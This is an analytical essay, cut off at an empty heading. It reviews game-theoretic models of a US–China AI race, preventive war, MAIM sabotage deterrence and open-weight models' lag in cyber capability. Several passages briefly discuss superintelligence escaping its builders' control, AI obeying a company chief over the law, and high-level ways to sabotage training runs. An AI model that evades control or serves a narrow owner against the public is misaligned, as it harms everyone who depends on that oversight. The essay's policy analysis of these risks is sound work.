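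When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1.5, two equal states run a 15 percent risk of one. With the gap, the risk falls to about 5.7 percent, because a catastrophe can now happen only if the racing laggard wins, and its chance of winning is 38 percent. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, and the leader only narrowly prefers to pause. If the harm were below 1.35, the leader would race as well, and the risk would return to 15 percent. A gap therefore reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. A growing gap might also tempt the laggard to sabotage or attack the leader, which this model leaves out.

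The thresholds move a lot when the assumptions change. For two equal states, the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable falls from 1.59 to 0.81 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, or to 0.76 if *σ* doubles. It rises to 2.93 if racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent and gives a correspondingly smaller boost.

In the paper's formulas, one of the two states always wins, and a larger *σ* means that a lead or a shortcut has less effect on which one. That is a good reason not to take shortcuts. But the paper presents *σ* as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and concludes that such uncertainty favours a pause. The formulas don't include the possibility that neither state succeeds.

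### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The left-hand column of payoffs above is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The right-hand column is a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that people who call it inevitable have mistaken it for a prisoner's dilemma.

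The two games differ in whether a state would still gain by racing if it knew that its rival would hold back. How bad a joint race would be doesn't determine which game the states are in. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the value of a joint race to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because a state gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. The game changes only when racing alone becomes worth less than joint restraint.

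*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the exact condition. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. Let *x* be the chance, below 0.5, that a cautious state still comes first when its rival accelerates. Let *c* now stand for the harm that acceleration by either state does to both. Accelerating alone raises a state's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is greater than *c*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so the states race if *c* is 1, while restraint is possible if *c* is 3.

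Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits, because both grow with the power of the system being built. People want to race because they expect superintelligence to overwhelm any army, but a system that could do that would also be a mortal danger to its builder if it escaped control. To overwhelm every army before other states caught up, it would probably also have to improve very fast, which would leave less time to work out how to control it. They add that racing could provoke a war, and that even a controllable superintelligence could destroy democracy in the country that built it.

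They allow that rational states might gamble with human survival. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. By the same reasoning, it would stop if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent.

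In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In the calculation for equal states above, with *C* at 5, the required chance is about one in five. If these payoffs are anywhere near right, a state could hold back even if it were quite suspicious of its rival and methods of verification were far from perfect.

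That conclusion depends on the payoffs, though. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wants to dominate others, or to win the next election, might value racing while its rival holds back much more highly. Governments also act on the danger they perceive. One that shares Zuckerberg's confidence that the market will solve alignment would see little danger in racing, and would act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma even if the true danger were enormous. Its rival would then have good reason to race too, however well it understood the danger.

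### What happens when the race lasts for years

Both two-state calculations so far treat the race as a single decision, but states and companies can change course every few months. Other researchers have begun to model this. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, treats the American-Chinese contest as a series of interactions. Repetition can help cooperation because each side can punish the other later for racing now. But the arrival of AGI might end the contest, leaving no later round for punishment.

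Abraham and colleagues deal with this by giving AGI some chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, the players earn ordinary returns on what they have built so far. These returns can make restraint unstable where it looked stable in the single decision, such as when the shared cost is 3 and the gain from accelerating is 1.6. In that case, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and each player keeps to one strategy throughout, restraint stops being stable once acceleration earns about 0.16 more per round. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to speed up even if it thinks the final prize isn't worth the risk.

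As AGI comes closer, those returns matter less and the final outcome matters more. In this example, that favours restraint. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, acceleration must yield 1.4 more per round before rivals abandon restraint. But if the shared loss is only 1, the same change makes restraint harder to sustain. A belief that superintelligence is near could therefore make rivals more or less careful, depending on whether they fear it more than they want it.

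Real governments and companies also have more than two options. They could keep developing AI while spending more on safety, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts that this would be rational under a narrow range of conditions. It also predicts that a pause would be harder to sustain with more players, in line with what Armstrong and colleagues found for no knowledge and full knowledge. This matters because the United States isn't really one player. Several companies there are close to each other at the frontier, and a president has only four years before the next election.

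These models also make the questionable assumption that the race ends when someone wins, so the winner's precautions determine whether there is a catastrophe. But a careless rival might build an unsafe superintelligence a few months after a careful winner builds a safe one. A lead would then provide only temporary safety, unless the winner used its superintelligence to stop the others or to protect against what they built.

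### How much the winner would gain

If coming first brought only a modest benefit, near-equal rivals would have little reason to cut safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first to build AGI would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. There may be no single step that brings victory, in which case a state would need a long lead to win.

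Long leads may be hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence of diminishing returns to computing power and data, which would make catching up with the frontier easier than advancing it. A rival can also train on the outputs of the leader's model or steal the model itself. In 2025, people generally placed AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can withstand the most determined operations by well-resourced states. Even a real lead in AI takes time to become military strength, because weapons such as drones still have to be manufactured in large numbers.

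The main reason for thinking otherwise is recursive self-improvement, which could turn a lead of a few weeks into a lead of several levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has made it more pressing since they wrote. But if several companies accelerate at once, none will gain a decisive lead unless it accelerates much more than the others and can keep its methods to itself.

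Near-equality therefore makes a shortcut more likely to decide who comes first, but it also makes coming first less valuable, because the loser is only just behind. The models of Armstrong and of the two states include only the first effect, since they keep the value of winning fixed while the gap changes. In the formula for the leader's safety, *Δ*/*e*, safety would stay the same if theft or imitation halved both the lead and the harm from coming second. It would fall if rivals were close but still believed that the winner would take everything, a combination that the language of an AI race encourages.

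### Whether the United States and China are racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state is racing to AGI if its main aim in frontier AI policy is to get there before others. Such a state would avoid slowing its own developers and would try to slow its rivals. A state can compete hard in AI without meeting this definition, and in July 2025 they thought there was not yet a race to AGI.

American officials talk as if there were a race. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. *Two Loops* (March 2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI that would shape the balance of power for decades. The commission, a congressional body, had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024.

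Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race with China partly to a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter export controls and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The warning may have been right, but many commissioners came from an industry that stood to benefit.

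American policy on AI has been less consistent than officials' speeches. President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected that these sales threaten a key American advantage (*Sharper*, 2026). A government whose top priority was reaching superintelligence first would probably not sell its rival the chips needed to build it.

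The companies look much more like racers than the government does. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that the real race was between American firms, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. Their spending fits that description, with four American companies announcing $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, a figure that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes from critics of a moratorium. These company budgets are weak evidence of what either state intends.

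China's leaders seem to have other priorities. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race, since China's "AI Plus" policy focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 apparently strengthened this policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that success gave Chinese leaders new confidence, and they urged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster.

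Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were running several different races: to make models more efficient, to get people to use them, and to build them into machines. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. He attributed this focus partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of computing power and capital. If the shortages are the main cause, China may start racing toward superintelligence when it gets more chips, whereas a focus that comes mainly from Beijing's priorities may last.

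There is also evidence that China wants AGI more than this suggests. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) calls it a top-priority project within the Communist Party's planning system. Among its examples is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. *China’s Embodied AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, documents state support for AI in robots and drones, partly as a path to AGI that relies less on the large models Americans favour. An observer who looked only for giant data centres might therefore underestimate the Chinese effort. Still, funding an institute and supporting robotics is much less than organising a country's AI policy around reaching AGI first.

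The more recent American research hasn't settled the question. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes still asks whether China is pursuing AGI and how far. He also sees better prospects for diplomacy on AI since the American and Chinese leaders met in May, which would be surprising if both governments were already committed to an all-out race. His colleague Daniel Remler wants policymakers to drop the "AI race" framing altogether but, according to CNAS's summary of his argument, thinks Chinese models threaten American security whoever is ahead.

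On balance, American companies are racing each other, and the United States and China are competing hard over AI, though neither state has made superintelligence its overriding aim. An arms race doesn't require that aim, only that each side respond to the other, and both are already doing so over the means of building AI. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, and some Chinese developers responded, according to CNAS, by extracting capabilities from American models without permission. Two CNAS analysts, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, now want the United States to restrict chipmaking equipment as well. Chan reports that China is trying to produce nearly everything it needs for chips at home.

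## Why one side's growing lead can provoke sabotage or war

A larger lead gives a careful developer more time to test its models, but it can also give a rival a reason to attack. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had earlier proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite both cases to warn that leaders might consider similar attacks on AI projects. The cases suggest that preventive war can be tempting, but they don't show that it is likely, since neither attack took place.

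### Why a declining state might fight now

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. If one has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, they could divide whatever they are disputing 80 to 20 and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and gives two main reasons why states may still fight. First, each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and has reason to mislead its rival about them. Second, neither state can trust the other to keep to a settlement, because no authority above them will enforce it.

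Preventive war comes from this lack of trust. A rising state may sincerely offer to keep sharing things equally, but its rival knows that once it is stronger, it can demand more. Fearon argues that growth in one side's power doesn't cause war by itself. If the rising state could bind itself to future restraint, both sides would do better by making a deal.

For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 1. Nearly all of its value lies in the future, so the settlement they reach after power has shifted is almost all that counts. War would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to it.

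If the declining state waits and its chance of winning a war falls to 0.2, the rising state's chance will be 0.8. After costs, the rising state could then expect 0.7 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.3 to avoid one. The declining state would rather fight now, when it can expect 0.4. If its chance would fall only to 0.35, the rising state would later concede up to 0.45, and the declining state could do better by waiting.

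| | Chance falls to 0.2 | Chance falls to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Most it could get by waiting | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 |
| What the declining state does | Fights | Doesn't fight |

In general, let the declining state's chance of winning be *p* now and *q* later, and let a war cost the declining state *d* and the rising state *r*. The declining state fights if *p* − *d* > *q* + *r*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *d* + *r*. It therefore fights if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs. Those costs total 0.2 in this example, so a fall of 0.3 would lead to war but a fall of 0.15 would not. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that preventive war and other failures of commitment share a mechanism, in which power shifts too far and too fast for a peaceful settlement to hold.

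Above the threshold, no later settlement can prevent the war. The figures in the table are for a rising state that concedes as much as it can, so peace below the threshold is possible but not certain. A rising state that bargained harder would offer its rival only enough to make a later war not worth fighting, which is 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 in the right-hand column. A rival that expected this offer would fight now.

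The rising state could also try to prevent war by making concessions now. In the left-hand column, giving the rival everything currently at stake would work if the present made up more than about a seventh of the total value. Concessions fail if both sides believe that whoever gets superintelligence first will stay dominant permanently, because almost all of the value then lies in the future.

### How AI could shift power that fast

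Armies and economies usually grow slowly enough for rivals to adjust. AI might advance too quickly for that if it takes over the work of improving itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a first-rate AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and has 10,000 copies. If the copies sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival three months behind when the leader sped up would need those three months to reach the same point, and by then the leader would have made another two and a half years' progress at the old rate.

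*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but if AI greatly accelerates research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability. Cotra expects police forces and armies to need AI to defend against other AI. If one company's model were far enough ahead, no other model could protect against it, and people might have to rely on Claude, for example, to protect them from Claude. If the company had trained the model to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep the model to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

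Such weapons would alarm Beijing as much as Washington. A company's promise of restraint would be even less reliable than a state's, because a new owner would not be obliged to keep it. A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the American government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies.

One remedy would be to keep several companies equally advanced, but Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race would leave less time for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would have to check that companies followed both rules. The first rule would shrink the hidden leads that frighten rivals, including foreign rivals if they were allowed to buy the models. But it could force a company to either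 stop using a useful internal model or sell it despite thinking it too dangerous to release.

A rival would have most to fear from AI that could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, undermining its nuclear deterrent. In the example above, this would make war more likely in two ways. It would lower the declining state's chance of winning later, and it would reduce the damage a later war would do to the rising state, which would then have less reason to concede anything. If a later war would do the rising state no damage, the declining state would fight now even if its chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.35, because it could get 0.4 by fighting now and at most 0.35 by waiting.

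AI could also make rivals disagree about who is stronger, since Rendall and colleagues point out that they are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Two states could then go to war, each expecting to win, which is Fearon's problem of private information. AI might help with the problem of trust, though. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could enable countries to make binding commitments, and a rising state that could make such a commitment would remove its rival's reason to strike early.

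### Whether states would go to war over it

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the country that starts the race could lose it, the race could cause a war, and everyone could lose control of the AI. The danger of losing control gives rivals a separate reason to attack. Even a rival that trusted the leader never to use superintelligence against it might doubt that the leader could control the system.

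They are still unsure that states would start a preventive war. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is also hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. In RAND's collection of essays on the race, Karl Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. An attack that stopped American research would prevent this.

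The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, would be more dangerous if each side also feared falling behind in AI.

Fearon himself doubts that AI could shift military power far enough. In his RAND essay, he argues that even superintelligence would be unlikely to make a nuclear-armed state safe to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, an attacker would need to destroy all the weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence.

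He thinks neither is likely, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test in advance. For example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The defender could make this harder by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding weapons in the attacker's own country. It could even move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of antisubmarine forces.

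If Fearon is right, the condition for preventive war is very hard to meet. Even a fall from 0.5 to zero wouldn't meet it if each side lost 0.25 by fighting, and both could lose far more in a nuclear war. His argument seems convincing about invasion, and it gives nuclear powers a good reason not to panic about a rival's lead.

It doesn't remove every reason to attack, however. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems with their own aims could threaten global security, so his essay doesn't address the case of a state that fears loss of control over AI. He also accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike for a time, which could lead to costly arms racing and make both sides more nervous in a crisis. Mueller emphasises that decisions depend on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. His example is Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of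 strategic desperation.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

A state might sabotage a rival's AI project even when it wouldn't go to war over it. Suppose again that the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.35. This isn't enough to make it fight, but if sabotage kept the chance at 0.5, the state would get 0.15 more in the later settlement. An attempt with an even chance of success would be worth 0.075 on average. The state would gain from trying if it expected to lose less than that from the attempt and any retaliation. A cyberattack that nobody could trace might well meet that condition.

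Hendrycks and colleagues propose to build a system of deterrence on this temptation. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to get sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, so it wouldn't try. The rivals would have a range of increasingly severe options:

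1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the project. Insiders could tamper with training data or weights, and hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model was disappointing.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Physically attack the data centres or power plants.
5. Attack many data centres at once or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

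Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI projects are too vulnerable for a state to rule out sabotage. To spy on most companies, a rival would need only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a bad result might not arouse suspicion. Building a huge data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It also wouldn't protect against hackers or disloyal staff.

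This is why they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They expect that China would see the site by satellite and would act rather than wait for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the AI. They think states can already deter each other in this way and only need to recognise it.

They don't expect the arrangement to stay peaceful on its own, so they propose several measures to stabilise it. Rivals should tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. States should also develop better cyberattacks, so that they need missiles less, and keep advanced chips from extremists and rogue regimes, because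 a threat of sabotage might not deter them.

Finally, they should open data centres to some kind of inspection. Otherwise a state might attack one that only runs a chatbot for the public. Inspection by AI might eventually show whether a site was training a dangerous model without revealing anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the standoff as temporary and hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards verification.

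### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

MAIM works only if each side can tell roughly what the other is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm could matter as much and leave no visible trace. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials, partly because its developers had needed less computing power than their American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. Spies would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Spying itself could cause trouble, because an agent who checks on a lab's progress can also steal its methods.

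Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, American officials might attack because they wrongly thought China was about to reach superintelligence. If they missed a real breakthrough, they might act too late. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side considers striking first because it thinks the other is about to strike.

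False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to superintelligence, and a warning sign appears 90 percent of the time if the rival is close and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. When the sign appears, the chance that the rival is close is still only 19 percent. A government that feared for its survival might attack anyway, and about four times out of five it would be attacking a project that posed no immediate threat.

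Fragmented access makes this worse because each additional holder is another project to watch, and any company with an unreleased model could be the one in the lead. Publishing a model's weights would let everyone see what that model can do, but it wouldn't reveal anything about a stronger model the developer had kept private.

MAIM also needs a red line, a point beyond which a project invites sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research. But companies are handing over the work gradually, and METR already attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. An outsider would struggle to tell when people had stopped making the important decisions. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that autonomous research might also lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond.

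Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. If sabotage had a 90 percent chance of success, a state that carried on would still have a 10 percent chance of getting superintelligence, whereas one that stopped would have none. Stopping early would save the money the state would have spent on data centres, but that probably won't sway a government that believes superintelligence would decide its future.

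Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive", and warn that states might act too early on poor intelligence. In his essay, Mueller recommends that a state trying to deter attacks on its AI consider threatening more than an equal response, because a rival who was losing the race might gladly accept damage to both sides' AI projects. If two rival governments followed his advice as well as MAIM, retaliation for one limited act of sabotage could lead to a much larger conflict.

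Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these are dangers of racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Rivals will spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks anyway, so it is better to have agreed steps and regular communication than improvised attacks. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. (The reply appeared in the same magazine as Arnold's article. Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief.)

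They answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They also say that in most projections autonomous research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

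Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race despite the threat, but they argue that it would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it refused all inspection and kept fortifying its sites, it would at least make its intentions clear.

Their reply is persuasive about poor observation and fear, which would exist without any doctrine, but less so about the advice to develop more cyberattacks. As the calculation above suggests, easier and more reliable sabotage is worth using against smaller leads, and a state with such weapons could use them to hold back an ordinary competitor. A government might also find the threats much easier to adopt than the inspections, since it can prepare an attack alone but needs its rival's consent to inspect a data centre. MAIM without inspections would have most of the dangers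 its critics describe.

### Whether an overwhelming lead would be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shares these fears but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, he argues that the United States and its democratic allies should get so far ahead that nobody can challenge them. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000.

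Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and use robot police who never disobey to make his own rule permanent. He also argues that a long lead would make AI safer. If the democracies were two years ahead, they could delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems, but if they were only two months ahead, they would have to race. This agrees with the race models, in which a lead is useful if the leader uses it to be more cautious.

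Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons. But a rising state can't make this kind of promise credible. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the United States would be able to destroy China's nuclear forces without significant casualties, so nothing would force it to keep its word.

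As the United States' lead grew from two months to two years, there would be a period when China could see the gap widening and could still do something about it. Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially, and expects states to be tempted to disable rivals' computing clusters before it is too late. His offer to China is partly meant to avoid a last-ditch attack, but he would make it only when victory was clear, and the temptation to attack would come earlier.

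A decisive lead could also endanger democracy in the United States, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that an American government would use it to work on safety. The Trump administration has said it intends to pursue global dominance in AI, and they find little sign that it cares whether superintelligence would share human aims.

Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese victory is reasonable, and it would be dangerous for the democracies to fall far behind. But his argument is weaker as a reason to seek a decisive lead, because such a lead would most tempt a rival to attack. A modest lead might allow some extra caution while frightening rivals less. By public measures, the gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight model is much closer to the two-month lead he describes than to the two-year one.

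### Whether faster development would help

Sarah Kreps, also writing for RAND, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. States are then likely to misjudge each other and assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962. She therefore argues that getting through this period quickly could be safer, provided development is open enough for governments to follow. Companies and states would publish test results and reveal roughly how much computing power they were using, but could keep their methods secret. AGI might then help prevent wars by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

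More openness would help with the false alarms that worry Arnold. It would also help with private information, since states that agree about who is stronger can settle more easily. But it doesn't solve the problem of trust. If a state correctly foresees that its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.2, a clearer view of the future only makes it more certain that it should fight now.

If the leader advances quickly, a rival has less time to organise an attack, but power also shifts further before the two sides can negotiate. Kreps recognises that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it. States would probably be more tempted to hide their progress in a fast, close race. In 2025, she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives much sooner, as many experts now expect, there will be less of the ambiguous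 period left to shorten and less time to build the openness her argument depends on.

### Making a rival's lead easier to survive

Another approach is to reduce how much a state would lose by being second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. In the sabotage example above, an attempt with an even chance of success is worth 0.075. If backup sites and better security cut that chance to one in ten, the attempt is worth only 0.015, and few states would take the risk.

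This conflicts with MAIM, which asks states to leave their AI projects exposed. Mueller thinks many resilience measures pose little or no threat to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumour of fortified data centres could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

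Whether protection prevents or provokes an attack depends on what a state protects. If the leader made its data centres invulnerable while its lead was growing, a rival might attack before the work was finished. Protecting the weaker side's nuclear forces, power grid and communications makes an attack less likely, because it limits how much that side could lose by not fighting now. The leader would therefore benefit from its rival having a secure nuclear deterrent, and could help by not developing ways to find the rival's submarines.

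## How long a head start lasts and whether it protects defenders

A common compromise between publishing a powerful AI model and withholding it is to give it first to the government and the operators of important systems, and later to everyone else. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, and Zuckerberg would do it by sharing intermediate checkpoints. This gives defenders a head start, the time before attackers or rivals get the same capability. In August 2026 more than 100 companies signed an open letter urging organisations to use this "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

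The compromise works only if defenders can find the flaws, write and test the fixes, and install them everywhere before the head start ends. Suppose a company that makes hospital software gets a new model six months before attackers do. If the company needs one month to find the flaws and another to fix them, hospitals have four months to install the update. A three-month head start would leave them only one month.

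### How far behind open-weight models are

Published estimates of the head start leave out unreleased models, and most measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. This lag matters to defenders because an attacker can run an open-weight model without any company monitoring its use or refusing requests.

In early December 2026, Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind, using Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores, which cover many kinds of task. By the same calculation, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind.

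The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that in October the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level the best closed model had reached six to seven months earlier. On its general index of AI capability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months between January and May. Since both figures come from the same group, the longer cyber lag probably isn't just a result of two groups using different methods.

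The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, found a slightly shorter lag in cyber ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. One of AISI's two methods used 70 tasks, from work that needs no technical training to problems for experts. On these, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

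Over a longer period, open models' lag behind closed ones has shrunk a lot. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* dates the first open model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo to July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI began selling it. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Some of these figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and a real attack is more like a private test. Moonshot also reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing it, so that model is probably further behind in hacking than the three-month figure suggests.

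How much time defenders have depends on who is attacking. A criminal with one gaming computer needs a model small enough to run on it, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models matched frontier models within a year. A gang that can rent servers could use the largest open-weight models, so it would be perhaps four to seven months behind. A rival state may have unreleased models of its own, and nobody has published an estimate of how far those lag behind the frontier.

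Early access for defenders adds to these figures. If defenders get a model two months before it goes on sale, and open-weight models match it six months after that, defenders have eight months before attackers can run an equally good model themselves. But attackers can try to misuse the closed model as soon as it is on sale, so defenders have only a two-month head start over those who get past its safeguards.

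### How long repairs take

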